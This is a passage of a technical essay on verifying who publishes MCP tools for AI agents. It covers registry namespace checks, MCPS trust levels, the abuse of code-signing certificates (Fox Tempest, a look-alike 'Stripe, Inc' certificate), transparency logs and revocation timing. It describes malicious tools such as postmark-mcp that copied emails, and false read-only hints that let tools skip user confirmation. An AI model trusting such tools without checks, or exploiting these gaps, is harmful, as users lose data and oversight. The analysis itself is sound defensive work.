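A reviewer can still test a tool from outside. *Exposed by Design* (2026) used the Corvus tool to audit 414 live servers over the internet. A reviewer could likewise create a test account with the note company, run searches through the tool and inspect the notes on the company's website. That would catch a careless error, but the company controls both the tool and the website, so it could hide a deliberate change. The results may also soon be out of date. According to Afsar, 41.6% of the servers confirmed in that audit disappeared within three days between measurement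 runs.

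## Establishing who the publisher is

When a client can't check what a tool does, it has to rely on the publisher's claims, so it needs to know who the publisher is. It can't learn this from how the server identifies itself. Since the July 2026 revision of MCP, servers should attach a name for themselves to every result, but nobody verifies that name. Model Context Protocol's *mcp_types*, part of the Python documentation, restricts the name's use to display, logging and debugging, "never behavior or security". The server at `free-notes.example` could give the note company's name, and a client that admitted servers by name would accept it.

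A key is harder to fake than a name, but something still has to link the key to a publisher. The table lists five ways to do this, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Link | What is checked | What an impostor must do | Whom a victim could pursue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-signed key | The signer holds the private key | Generate a key and type in the publisher's name | Nobody identifiable |
| Key seen before | The key matches the one from an earlier visit | Reach the client first, or steal the key | Nobody identifiable |
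| Domain or registry name | The publisher controls the domain or account | Take it over, or register a similar one | Whoever registered it, if they gave true details |
| Certificate for an organization | The organization exists and applied for the certificate | Steal an organization's identity, or invent one | The named organization, if it really applied |
| Automated build | A particular workflow in a particular repository made the signature | Take over the repository or interfere with its build | The repository's owner, perhaps known only by an account name |

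A client can recognize a key it has seen before without knowing who owns it. If that key has signed `search_notes` for a year without trouble, the client has some reason to expect the next version to be harmless too.

Whether a build identity or a certificate is the stronger link depends on the purpose. A build identity leads back to source code and leaves no long-lived key to steal, although the TanStack attackers misused a genuine build identity. A certificate names a legal entity, which is more useful to a victim seeking compensation.

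### How the official MCP registry checks names

The official MCP registry is a public catalog, still in preview, that lists where clients can find servers. Each server's name begins with a namespace, which only a verified publisher can use. Model Context Protocol describes two main kinds of check.

A publisher who logs in through GitHub as `alice` can use names that begin with `io.github.alice/`. To use an organization's namespace, the publisher must be an owner of the organization; otherwise any member could overwrite its servers. An automated build on GitHub can also prove its identity to the registry and publish without anyone logging in.

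A publisher can instead prove control of a web domain. For the note company, the steps would be roughly these:

1. The company generates a key pair.
2. It puts the public key in the DNS records of `notes.example`, or in a file at a fixed address on its website.
3. Its publishing software signs the current time with the private key.
4. The registry fetches the public key from the domain and checks the signature.

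The company can then publish under `example.notes/`, its domain name in reverse.

The registry also checks that a publisher controls the package it lists. According to Model Context Protocol's *Package Types*, an npm package must contain the server's registry name, so only someone who can edit the package can claim it. For remote servers, the registry verifies the namespace but, according to Model Context Protocol, not control of the server's address. A remote server's name therefore identifies who wrote the catalog entry but not who runs the server.

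These checks would have helped with `postmark-mcp` only if users had looked closely at the namespace. The package's publisher could not have listed it under Postmark's domain, but could have listed it under a personal GitHub namespace and passed every check. The registry would probably not have caught the malicious line, because it leaves security scanning to package registries and to the marketplaces that reuse its data. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware but keep servers with security vulnerabilities.

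### The MCPS trust levels

The MCPS draft turns identity checks into a scale. Each party presents a passport, a signed document that ties its key to a web origin. A Trust Authority, which plays the part of a certificate authority, normally issues the passport. Sharif defines the same five levels in the March and August 2026 versions:

| Level | Requirement | What someone posing as the note company would need |
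|---|---|---|
| L0 | None; a self-signed passport is enough | Nothing |
| L1 | Any Trust Authority has signed the passport | An authority of their own |
| L2 | An authority that the client already trusts has signed it | A passport from that authority |
| L3 | The authority has also confirmed control of the web origin, and tool definitions must be signed | Control of the company's web address |
| L4 | The authority has also carried out a security audit, both sides authenticate, and the client checks for revocation in real time | Control of the address and a passed audit |

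Passport holders can't promote themselves. A client must treat a self-signed passport as L0 even if it has a 4 in its trust-level field.

L1 adds almost nothing. Any organization may run a Trust Authority, so an impostor could set one up and sign its own passport. Sharif guards against this by requiring clients to treat a passport as L0 unless its chain of signatures leads to an authority they already trust. But a passport from a trusted authority can already meet L2.

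Only L4 requires a security audit, and the level rules don't specify what the audit must examine. Someone who registered an address that looked like the note company's could reach L3 without deceiving anybody at the authority.

No level requires checking the publisher's legal name. Even at L4, the only verified identity the rules guarantee a victim is a web address.

### A real company with a misleading name

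Checking a legal name has a different problem, which is that a genuine identity can still mislead. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky. The well-known payment processor of that name is incorporated in Delaware. Carroll then obtained an Extended Validation certificate, a web certificate for which the authority checks that the company legally exists. Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018) quotes him as saying that the whole process took under an hour of work and cost about $177. Apple's Safari browser showed "Stripe, Inc" in place of the web address, as Willison (2017) noted, so an attacker wouldn't have needed a convincing domain name.

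The authority had followed its procedure. DigiCert (2018), a competing authority, acknowledged that Carroll had created a real business in good standing and was entitled to the certificate under the guidelines. Another authority later issued one to the same company. Hardeman (2018) opened an online discussion in response, and one participant argued that the new certificate fully complied with the guidelines.

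Comodo, which had issued the first certificate, revoked it after at least four months. Sectigo's *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate* (2018) defends the decision by citing an industry rule against "misleading" certificates, and points out that Carroll chose the name because people might confuse the two companies. Both positions are reasonable, because the certificate correctly identified Carroll's company, but a customer who saw only the name would have thought of the other one.

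A rival could also register a company under the note company's name in another state and sign its own `search_notes`. A client could reduce confusion by showing the verified domain and place of registration next to the name. The client would still have to determine which company the user meant, and even a correct match would reveal nothing about how that company behaves.

### Fox Tempest

Criminals can also pass identity checks with other people's identities. A group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest sold this as a service. From May 2025, other criminals could upload malware to the group's website and get it back with a valid signature. The certificates came from Artifact Signing, Microsoft's signing service for software publishers, and each lasted only 72 hours. Microsoft attributes over 1,000 certificates and hundreds of Azure cloud accounts to the group.

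Artifact Signing requires applicants to pass detailed identity checks. Microsoft thinks Fox Tempest very likely used stolen identities from the United States and Canada. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* also mentions invented identities and impersonation of legitimate organizations. An identity check can confirm that an applicant's details belong to a real person or company without detecting that the applicant is someone else, so the resulting certificate might name a person or company that was impersonated.

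The order form offered three plans at $5,000, $7,500 and $9,000, according to Microsoft's text, though Microsoft's description of the form gives slightly different figures. Customers who paid more moved up the queue. One customer, a ransomware group, had fake Microsoft Teams installers signed and promoted them through paid advertisements. The installers opened a back door into victims' computers, and in some cases the group then deployed ransomware.

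Microsoft revoked the certificates and removed the fraudulent accounts. In May 2026 it unsealed a lawsuit in New York, seized the group's website and took hundreds of its virtual machines offline. It also tightened its verification of applicants. The operators responded by trying to move their customers to another company's signing service.

In a collection of malware that ended in October 2024, Zhao and colleagues found that abuse of Microsoft's certificates was low compared with its share of legitimate signing, and suggested that Microsoft might be highly effective at preventing abuse. Their data do not cover Fox Tempest, which began operating about seven months after the collection ended.

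### Signed malware and unwanted programs

In *Certified PUP*, Kotzias, Matic and colleagues (2015) analyzed 356,000 suspicious Windows files from 2006 to early 2015, of which 142,000 were signed. They separated malware from potentially unwanted programs, such as adware and installers that bundle other software. Among signed files, 99.8% of the unwanted programs had certificates from recognized authorities, compared with 37% of the malware. They concluded that identity checks were some barrier to malware but none to unwanted programs.

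This is probably because an adware company can often operate openly under its own name. One such operation, OutBrowse, used 40 companies in six countries to obtain 97 certificates. A tool that sold users' search phrases might resemble adware more than ransomware. Its publisher could be a registered company with a vague privacy policy and no need to hide from a certificate authority.

For *Certified Malware*, Kim, Kwon and Dumitras reviewed more than 150,000 malware samples from a 2014 data set and found 325 that were signed, according to Threatpost's *Assessing Weaknesses in Public Key Infrastructure*. Security Affairs' *Malware signed with stolen Digital code-signing certificates continues to bypass security software* reports that 189 of those had valid signatures. Signed malware was rare in this sample, but attackers had an incentive to sign it because antivirus programs often skipped signed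 files. A client that skipped confirmations for signed tools would create the same incentive.

Attackers can also buy certificates. *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) studied four leading underground vendors. According to slides from the project, OWASP's *Black Market of Code signings certs*, the vendors seemed to get certificates directly from certificate authorities and could keep up with demand. The researchers suspected that the vendors used shell companies or impersonated real ones.

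Zhao and colleagues tried to establish how abusers had obtained 23,252 certificates from public certificate authorities, but could do so for only 602. Abusers had stolen the key in 284 cases, used a stolen identity in 193 and invented an identity in 125. The identity check had therefore failed in about half of these 602 cases. Certificate authorities often rely on government records and company databases, which are less reliable in some countries than in others. Armenia was among the top three countries for invented identities, but ranked 85th among legitimate signers.

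### Why bad publishers might sign more often

Certified publishers can be worse than uncertified ones, as with the TRUSTe website seal described earlier. Edelman compared TRUSTe's list of certified sites with ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose software checked downloads for spyware and entered single-use email addresses into websites' forms to see which sites led to spam.

TRUSTe replied that the study contained inaccuracies and that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. It added that its own program tended to err toward trusting companies, while SiteAdvisor sometimes erred the other way. One can fairly object that the seal and the ratings measured different things. But harshness alone doesn't explain the gap, because a harsh rating system would also mark down sites without the seal. To produce the gap, SiteAdvisor would have to be especially harsh on the kinds of sites that seek seals, and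 the gap remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites.

Seals appeal to dubious sites, and Edelman (2006) also points to the certifier's incentives. A certifier that earns a fee for each certificate and nothing for a rejection has little reason to be strict. Edelman contrasts TRUSTe with a competing seal, BBBOnline, so the problem may lie more in how a certifier works than in certification itself.

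The same thing could happen with signed tools. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 publishers are dishonest, and that the honest ones are 200 established companies and 750 hobbyists. All the companies sign, because the cost is trivial for them. Only 75 hobbyists do, since they give their tools away and gain little from a certificate. Of the dishonest publishers, 30 sign because clients take fewer precautions with signed tools. Then 30 of 305 signers are dishonest (9.8%), compared with 20 of 695 non-signers (2.9%). Signers are more than three times as likely to be dishonest, even if every certificate names the right party. The gap would shrink if clients treated signed tools as cautiously as unsigned ones, because dishonest publishers would have less reason to sign.

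### The cost of a new name

Identity checks make it expensive for a publisher to come back after getting caught, which is a better reason to use them than picking out honest publishers. Suppose a tool that steals notes earns its publisher $300 a day, and researchers expose it after eight days, as they did with `postmark-mcp`. The publisher makes $2,400. If a new identity is just a new self-signed key, the publisher can do the same thing again the next day at no cost. If a new identity costs $5,000, the lowest price Microsoft quotes for Fox Tempest, the scheme loses money. Ransomware groups would still pay that price because they can extort far more from a single victim.

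Fox Tempest's prices are evidence that the checks were a real obstacle, since criminals wouldn't pay thousands of dollars for something they could easily get themselves. The low share of signed malware with recognized certificates in the data from Kotzias and colleagues is further evidence of this.

The deterrent is weaker if one operation can collect many certificates cheaply. Kotzias and colleagues list prices of $60 to $500 for one-year certificates. At those prices, OutBrowse's 97 certificates would have cost at most about $48,500, plus the expense of setting up companies. A large adware business may be able to afford that.

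Certifiers also have to recognize when an abusive publisher applies again. Industry rules require them to track publishers who intentionally sign suspect code and to refuse those publishers new certificates. Yet Zhao and colleagues describe an attacker who used false identities to obtain 16 more certificates from Sectigo after it had revoked the first two. Other abusers changed a company's name slightly, for instance by replacing the capital "I" in "SOLUTIONS" with a lowercase "l", or an ordinary space with a special one that looks the same. Such changes could also get a publisher past a client that keeps a list of banned publisher names.

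A new name in the MCP registry costs little because a GitHub account is free and a domain is cheap. Raising the price would also burden honest hobbyists, who may not want to pay $539 for a one-year certificate, the price Zhao and colleagues give for DigiCert. A client could instead give weight only to names with a long, clean record. An honest hobbyist can build that record for free, while a publisher caught misbehaving has to start again or acquire someone else's established account.

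## Holding a publisher to a signed declaration

A publisher with an established name risks its reputation by making a false statement, but only if other people can link the statement to that name. Suppose `search_notes` deletes old notes, and a user complains that its definition included a promise never to alter any. If the definition was unsigned, the publisher can reply that a gateway or the user changed the text. A signature gives the user evidence to show anyone that the wording is the publisher's.

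Cryptographers call this property non-repudiation, and it depends on the key pair. If the company and the user had protected the definition with one shared secret, either could have written it, and a third party couldn't tell which of them did. Sharif warns that logs of signed MCPS messages may have legal implications, because someone could present a message as evidence of which agent sent it and when.

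The client has to keep the full signed definition for this to work. A pinned hash contains neither the text nor the signature.

### From a false hint to a penalty

A signed lie costs the publisher nothing unless four things happen:

1. Someone detects that the declaration is false.
2. They show what the tool actually did.
3. They link both the declaration and the behavior to a person or company within reach.
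4. Someone with the power to do so imposes a cost.

The signature only links the declaration to its publisher. It can help show that the company promised not to alter notes, but not that its tool altered any. Under MCPS the server also signs its replies, so a user could prove which matches a search returned, but not what happened to the notes afterward. Researchers can read the code of a local package such as `postmark-mcp`. With a remote server, the user may have only a backup from before the search, and the company can blame another program for the missing notes.

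Even linking a signed declaration to its publisher may require a third party's help. Sharif notes that passport identifiers in MCPS are pseudonyms, which don't reveal who operates an agent unless the Trust Authority cooperates.

The company can also admit that the signature is valid but claim that a thief made it. The MCPS draft lists stolen keys among the threats it doesn't defend against. A signature doesn't show whether the owner or a thief made it, and a dishonest company could leak its own key to make the excuse credible. But the excuse is weak if the company's own server sent out the definition for months, or if the company reported the theft only after a researcher exposed the tool. It is also harder to believe if the key was in a hardware device designed never to release it, which Sharif recommends at the highest trust level. A directory could settle the matter in advance by making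 publishers responsible for whatever their keys sign until they report a theft.

### When deception doesn't pay

A publisher that cares only about money will be deterred if

p × L > G

where p is the chance of getting caught and having to pay, L is the loss in that case, and G is the gain from deceiving. The figures below are invented. The established company sells its users' search phrases, and the disposable identity belongs to the publisher from the previous section who steals notes for eight days.

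| | Established company | Disposable identity |
|---|---|---|
| Gain (G) | $50,000 | $2,400 |
| Loss if caught (L) | $2,000,000 | $20 |
| Chance of paying (p) | 10% | 90% |
| Expected penalty (p × L) | $200,000 | $18 |

The company's 10% is the product of the chances of the four steps: 30% for detection, 70% for proof of the behavior, 95% for the link to the company and 50% for a penalty. The company has a small chance of paying but could lose most of its business, so it can expect to lose more from deception than it gains. The other publisher will almost certainly lose the account, but replacing it costs only $20. A court could threaten this publisher with the same $2 million, but if only one such publisher in 1,000 ever paid, the expected penalty would rise by $2,000 and still be less than the gain.

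The signature accounts for only part of the company's expected penalty. Suppose that without one, the company could deny the declaration more easily, and the chance of linking it to the company fell from 95% to 60%. The expected penalty would then fall from about $200,000 to $126,000. Deception would still be unprofitable if it gained the company $50,000 and profitable if it gained $300,000. The signature would change the company's decision only if the gain was between $126,000 and about $200,000.

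The condition also assumes that the publisher knows the declaration is false. A penalty can still give a careless publisher a reason to check. If a false hint has an expected penalty of $200,000, a test that reduces the chance of one from 10% to 2% saves $16,000 on average, so a publisher should be willing to pay $5,000 for it. But a publisher can also avoid the risk without paying for a test by leaving the hint out. Heavy penalties for false reassurance could therefore reduce the number of useful hints as well as false ones.

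### Transparency logs

A dishonest publisher is less likely to be caught if it shows different definitions to different people. It could send ordinary users a definition of `search_notes` with `readOnlyHint: true` and send a known security researcher one with `false`. Both signatures would be valid, and neither recipient would see a contradiction.

A transparency log is a public record designed so that nobody, including its operator, can alter or remove an entry without leaving evidence. Web browsers already use such logs to help expose wrongly issued certificates. For tools, one could work like this:

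1. The publisher submits each signed definition to the log.
2. The log's software hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, called the root, remains. The operator signs the root.
3. The client accepts a definition only if it comes with proof that the log contains it. The proof is the short list of hashes needed to get from that entry to the root. It takes three hashes for a log of eight entries and 20 for about a million.
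4. When the log grows, the operator provides another short proof that the new root still includes all the old entries in the same order.
5. Anyone can run a monitor, a program that reads the whole log and looks for conflicting entries.

The note company would then have to log both definitions, where a monitor could find them, because clients would reject any definition missing from the log. The log's operator could help the company by showing different logs to different people, so clients or independent witnesses also need to compare the log roots they receive. Some differences between definitions are legitimate, since MCP servers may offer different tools to callers with different permissions. Two definitions with the same tool name and version number but opposite hints would be much harder to explain.

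A log also makes the stolen-key excuse less convincing. The company could monitor the log for definitions it hadn't signed, so it would have to explain why it didn't complain about a false one that had been there for six months.

If the company falsely declares `true` to everyone, a log can't show that the declaration is false, because the log contains one entry and every proof is valid.

### What the tool directories require

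The most immediate penalty for a false hint is removal from a directory. Anthropic requires tool descriptions to "precisely match actual functionality" and servers to provide all applicable annotations. It conducts initial and ongoing reviews and can remove a listing at any time for any reason, but it has no obligation to monitor listings. The directory's terms also require publishers to promise that their information is accurate and up to date, and to cover any claims against Anthropic arising from their software. Publishers make these promises to Anthropic, not to users who might lose their notes.

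Most listings get less scrutiny than these rules might suggest. According to Anthropic's review criteria, the company automatically scans every submission and lists it as a "Community" connector by default. Reviewers test each tool only if Anthropic selects the connector for "Verified" review. Tools run the same way under either label, and those marked read-only can run without a confirmation for each call, depending on user and organization settings. A false read-only hint could therefore remove a confirmation before anyone at Anthropic has tested the tool.

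OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require publishers to set three of the four hints, all but `idempotentHint`, explicitly to true or false. Publishers must verify their identity, and OpenAI may remove them for misrepresentation or hidden behavior. OpenAI has rejected at least one submission over hints. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, the developer Hyunje_kim quotes a notice from OpenAI that one or more annotations didn't appear to match the tool's behavior. Hyunje_kim suspected the cause was a tool marked read-only that created sessions on the company's server. This looks like an honest mistake, and a reviewer caught it before publication.

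OpenAI scans hosted servers daily after publication, according to its guide *Upload and submit your plugin*. If a scan flags a changed definition, OpenAI holds the update and keeps using the approved definition. This limits rug pulls that change the definition, but it can delay an honest correction. If the note company added deletion to `search_notes` and changed the hint from `true` to `false`, a held update would leave `true` in place while the new code was already running. The guide covers checks on tool definitions, but not whether a change to the code alone would trigger a check.

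Anthropic's and OpenAI's directories also define some hints differently. Anthropic wants `destructiveHint: true` on tools that "modify or delete data", while OpenAI wants `false` for writes that only add something and can't do irreversible harm. A tool that adds a note might therefore need `true` for Anthropic and `false` for OpenAI. The publisher would have to sign two definitions of the same tool, and a monitor that found both in a log could wrongly flag them as evidence of a lie.

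### Deceptive claims under US law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive business practices in the United States. The FTC charged the developer of the fertility app Premom with deceiving users by sharing their sensitive information with third parties, including two companies based in China. The FTC (2023) alleges that the developer kept sharing data with those two companies while promising privacy until the summer of 2020, when Google told the developer that some of the transfers broke Google Play store rules and the Washington Post asked for comment. The FTC filed its complaint almost three years later, in May 2023.

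The FTC can also pursue individuals. In a case about the messaging app Sendit, it accused both the company and its chief executive of violating the act. Among other things, it alleged that the app falsely promised users that if they bought a membership, they would learn who had sent them anonymous messages. Setting up a company therefore doesn't necessarily protect the person behind a false declaration.

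Neither case involved a tool annotation, so it is unclear how the law would apply to one. A court might have to decide whether a field that only software reads can deceive a consumer. The publisher could also argue that MCP defines the field as a hint that clients should not trust by default. The sentence "Never alters a note" would probably make a stronger case if the client had shown it to the user.

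### Two European laws

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to another device or network (McCann FitzGerald, *Cyber Resilience Act*). Most of its obligations apply from December 11, 2027. However, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since September 11, 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*). They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours (DLA Piper, 2026). The duty extends to products already on the market, even those the manufacturer no longer supports, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says that manufacturers don't have to search their old products for problems.

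These duties concern security rather than truthfulness, so a wrong hint isn't in itself an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident. A publisher who added malicious code on purpose is also unlikely to report it. The act could still weaken a publisher's excuse that its key was stolen. If a thief had used the note company's key to publish a malicious version, the company would probably have had to report it within a day of finding out. If it first mentioned the theft a year later, it would have to explain why it hadn't reported it earlier. It is less clear how the act applies to a tool offered only as an online service.

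The revised Product Liability Directive is more likely to help a user get compensation. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and it covers AI and other software (LexBlog, 2025). Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, also lists software as a service, so the directive could cover remote tools. It allows claims for destroyed or corrupted data unless the data are for professional use, so a user who lost personal notes might qualify. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would protect many hobbyists.

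As of December 5, 2026, the new rules do not yet apply to any product. According to Reed Smith, member states have until December 9 to adopt them, and the rules cover products placed on the market after December 8. In June, Jones Day (2026) reported that only about a third of member states had published draft laws.

No court has yet applied the new rules to a tool annotation. A user would have to show a defect and resulting damage, not just a false hint. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, so a signed promise not to alter notes could help show what the user was entitled to expect. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) also allows national claims based on contract, warranty or fault. A signed declaration might count as a warranty in some countries, but that is also untested.

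### Evidence from app privacy labels

App stores offer the closest natural test of whether identified publishers make accurate declarations. Since December 2020, Apple has asked developers to fill in a privacy label for each app, stating what data the app collects and why. Developers sign their apps, and Apple knows who they are and can remove an app from the store. But Apple says it has not verified the labels.

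*Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared these labels with what iPhone apps sent over the internet. The researchers collected 366,685 apps and used automated screening to choose 6,332 to run. Their software operated each app for three minutes while recording its network traffic and requests for sensitive data. It then estimated why the app had sent each item and compared the result with the label.

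Of the 5,102 apps that completed the test, 3,423 (67%) had labels that didn't match their behavior. In 3,281 apps, the label left out data the app collected, and in 1,628 it gave the wrong purpose. Some apps had both problems. In 347 cases, developers said the data served the app's own functions when the app used it for advertising.

The screening favored apps that handled sensitive data or had labels that conflicted with their privacy policies, so the 67% isn't an estimate for the whole App Store. In a check against manual testing, 89% of the mismatches the software reported were real, but it missed many others. The researchers put its recall at 60.6%, though their counts imply about 55% (67 of 122 mismatches).

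Many developers probably didn't know their labels were wrong. Apps often include other companies' code, and developers have to declare what that code collects. Xiao and colleagues examined the instructions that 18 such companies gave developers for filling in the label, and found that 14 companies' instructions were incomplete, incorrect or vague. For example, code from the analytics company Flurry collected precise locations in 76 apps, but Flurry's instructions didn't tell developers to declare this. The threat of a penalty can't deter a false declaration that the developer believes is true, though it could encourage the developer to check.

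App publishers' declarations are still often inaccurate. *AVP-Inspect* (Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues, 2026) tested 324 apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset for up to 20 minutes each and found at least one violation in 188 of them (58%), counting errors in privacy policies, labels and manifests. Labels accounted for 1,785 of the 3,452 violations. Some concerned fairly minor details, such as the app's version. *PrivPRISM* (2026) audited nearly 5,000 Android apps and found that 81% misrepresented their data practices in the store's Data Safety section.

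Manifests are the closest equivalent to signed tool annotations. A manifest is a file inside the app, so the app's signature covers it, and the developer uses one field to declare whether the app tracks users. Among the 84 Vision Pro apps with a manifest, Xiong and colleagues found 23 that set this field to false but sent data to known tracking domains. Some of these apps' developers could have a defense, because Apple defines tracking narrowly and the list of domains includes analytics services.

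The researchers reported their findings to Apple, which reproduced them, and to the developers of 119 apps. Only 10 of the developers had replied by the time the paper appeared. Two agreed to improve their disclosures, and others defended their labels or disputed the findings. Apple already knew who the developers were, so the weak points were detection and penalties.

Tool hints may be more accurate than privacy labels, because four yes-or-no fields are easier to fill in than a form with 32 kinds of data and six purposes. Users are also more likely to notice a deleted note than a location sent to an advertiser. The label results are therefore a better guide to hidden behavior, such as a search tool sending each phrase to another company, than to obvious damage.

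## Withdrawing trust after a false declaration or a stolen key

If a publisher's signing key leaks, clients will go on accepting signatures made with it even after the publisher switches to a new key. Someone has to publish a revocation, which is a notice that clients should no longer trust a particular key, certificate or version of a tool, or anything from a particular publisher.

| What went wrong | What to withdraw | Reason |
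|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the note company's key | The key, in every certificate that contains it | The thief can sign anything, but the company's tools are sound and it can sign them again |
| An impostor gets a certificate in the company's name | That certificate | The company's own certificates are still good |
| The company marks `search_notes` read-only by mistake | That version of the tool | Its other declarations may be true |
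| The company lies about `search_notes` | All its tools, under all its keys | Clients have lost their reason to believe its other declarations |

A false declaration can be a mistake or a lie, and the two can look the same at first. A directory could therefore withdraw the version with the false declaration immediately, then withdraw the publisher's other tools if an investigation finds deception.

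Partial revocations are common in Windows software. Zhao and colleagues grouped certificates that seemed to belong to the same holder. In 315 groups, certificate authorities had revoked some of the certificates used to sign malware but left others active.

### Lists, status checks and short-lived certificates

A certificate authority can publish a revocation list, which identifies each revoked certificate and gives the date of revocation and sometimes a reason. Clients download the whole list at intervals. A client can instead query a status service about a single certificate. This uses less data, but it reveals to the service's operator which publisher's tools the client is using, and the service has to be available whenever the client sends a query.

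An authority can also issue certificates that expire within hours or days, so that a stolen key soon becomes useless without a revocation notice. This doesn't stop abusers who can keep getting new certificates, as Fox Tempest did with its 72-hour ones.

Without trusted timestamps, honest publishers' signatures would also fail when their certificates expired. When a publisher signs a tool definition, a separate time-stamping authority signs a record of the time, so a client can later confirm that the publisher signed while its certificate was valid. But timestamps also preserve malicious signatures. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) explains that Windows malware with a valid timestamp stays trusted after its certificate expires, unless the certificate authority revokes the certificate.

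### How the revocation date decides which signatures survive

When signatures have trusted timestamps, a revocation needs an effective date. Clients reject signatures made after that date and accept earlier ones. Suppose the note company's certificate takes effect on January 1 and a thief copies the key on June 10. The thief signs a false definition on June 12. The company signs a new version of `search_notes` on June 20 and discovers the theft on July 5.

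| Revocation date | Company's version of March 3 | Thief's definition of June 12 | Company's version of June 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| June 10 | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| July 5 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

Withdrawing trust from the day of discovery leaves the thief's definition valid. June 10 is the best date, but no date rejects the thief's definition while keeping the company's version of June 20. This overlap is common. Zhao and colleagues found that 78% of stolen certificates were still used to sign harmless software after the theft.

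Setting the revocation date to the start of the certificate's validity period is called hard revocation, and setting any later date is called soft revocation. Hard revocation suits a deceptive publisher, who controlled the key from the beginning. Kotzias and colleagues proposed it in 2015 to deal with timestamped malware. Hard revocation is also safer after a theft if nobody knows when the key was stolen. The company would have to sign all its definitions again, but for a server it runs itself, that means replacing a few short texts.

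Only hard revocation is safe with the Assay and MCPS drafts, because soft revocation depends on a signing time that the signer can't change, and neither draft provides one. A thief could sign in June and date the signature March.

### Revocation in MCPS

Sharif's August draft requires revocation checks only at L4, the highest trust level. The Trust Authority that issues L4 passports must publish a signed list of revoked passports, answer queries about individual passports, or both. The answer to a query is "active", "revoked", "expired" or "unknown". Clients must reject any list or answer that the authority hasn't signed.

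The client gets the status service's address from the authority or from its own settings, never from the server it is checking. Otherwise, a server with a revoked passport could send the client to a machine that replayed an old "active" answer. Each answer also includes a signed time, so the client can detect an old one. The list offers less protection against replay because its signed time shows only when the authority last changed it. The client can't tell from an old time whether the list is still current or an outdated copy.

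By default, clients refresh the list every 300 seconds, and they may use a saved response for up to 300 seconds if the service is unreachable. After that, an L4 client must refuse the passport. The same rule applies at L1 to L3 if the operator has switched on revocation checks, which are off by default at those levels. An L3 client must require a signature for `search_notes`, but with checks off by default, it might never check whether the signer's passport has been revoked.

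There may also be a gap at L4. The draft's steps for verifying a message include a revocation check, but its steps for verifying a tool definition don't. If a gateway passed on the note company's definition, a client that followed the steps literally would check whether the gateway's passport had been revoked, but not whether the company's had.

After a theft, the company generates a new key and requests a passport that includes a hash of the old public key. The authority can then revoke every passport tied to the old key. Anyone can hash a public key, so the authority needs some other evidence that the request comes from the company. Sharif also recommends supporting a grace period when clients accept both the old and new passports. This helps with routine key changes, but after a theft it gives the thief more time to use the stolen key.

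All these procedures revoke a publisher's credentials rather than individual false declarations. The revocation list contains only passport identifiers, with no tool names, versions, reasons or effective dates. If the company wrongly marks `search_notes` as read-only, the authority can either disable everything the company signs with that passport or do nothing. The company can sign a corrected definition, but the old signature remains valid. If the correction changes the description, clients at L3 and L4 will by default reject the corrected tool because its hash no longer matches the pinned one.

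### Removing a version from the MCP registry

The official MCP registry lets publishers withdraw a single version, which suits an honest mistake better. According to a copy of the registry's code on GitCode (2026), a change made in February lets publishers mark one version, or all of them, as active, deprecated or deleted. They can attach a message of up to 500 characters and change the status back later. The note company could mark the faulty version of `search_notes` as deprecated and use the message to tell users which version to install instead.

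The registry's maintainers also use the "deleted" status when they remove malware. Deleted versions disappear from ordinary listings, but their metadata usually remains available. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* recommends that marketplaces copying the registry keep each server's status up to date. Under this guidance, marketplaces are expected to collect data about once an hour and may keep or drop deleted servers.

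The documented process doesn't include notifying clients that have already installed the server. Deleting a registry entry doesn't delete the package either, so the Model Context Protocol project asks people to report a malicious server first to the service that hosts its package, such as npm. Even if npm removes the package, installed copies keep running, as they did with `postmark-mcp`. A remote server can also keep answering at the same address. A client could look up the status of each installed version, because the registry's data is public, but the registry doesn't guarantee availability.

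### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which clients continue to trust something they shouldn't. Its length is

W = D + P + C

where D is the time until someone detects the problem, P is the time to confirm it, decide what to do and publish a revocation, and C is the time until clients stop using saved information.

Suppose a thief signs a false definition of `search_notes` and serves it with code that deletes notes. Someone notices after eight days, the time it took researchers to expose `postmark-mcp`, and the authority takes one more day to revoke the company's passport. In the worst case, a client saves an "active" answer just before the revocation and relies on it almost five minutes later, when it fetches the tool list again. The client can then reuse that list for its stated lifetime, which is also five minutes in Model Context Protocol's sample reply.

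| Stage | Time | Share of the window |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 8 days | 88.8% |
| Confirmation, decision and publication | 1 day | 11.1% |
| Saved status answer | 5 minutes | 0.04% |
| Saved tool list | 5 minutes | 0.04% |

Halving the detection time would shorten the window by four days, while eliminating both caches would save ten minutes.

The tool-list cache can add a significant delay because the server chooses its lifetime. A dishonest server could set it to 30 days, longer than all the other stages combined. A client can prevent this delay by setting its own maximum or checking for revocation before each call.

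Revocation affects only later calls. A user who searched 20 times a day would make about 180 searches during this window, and any notes those searches deleted would stay lost unless the user had a backup. Revocation also could not retrieve the emails that `postmark-mcp` had already copied. At the daily rate Koi guessed, it would have copied 24,000 to 120,000 emails over eight days.

### How long revocation takes in Windows software

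Nobody has measured these delays for signed MCP tools, but *The Broken Shield* measured part of the process for Windows programs. A revocation list gives a revocation's effective date, which may be months before the authority published it. To find the publication dates, Kim and colleagues downloaded 215 lists every day from April 16 to September 10, 2017, and recorded 2,617 newly revoked certificates. They matched 254 of these to malware samples and measured the time from the first detection of the malware to the publication of the revocation.

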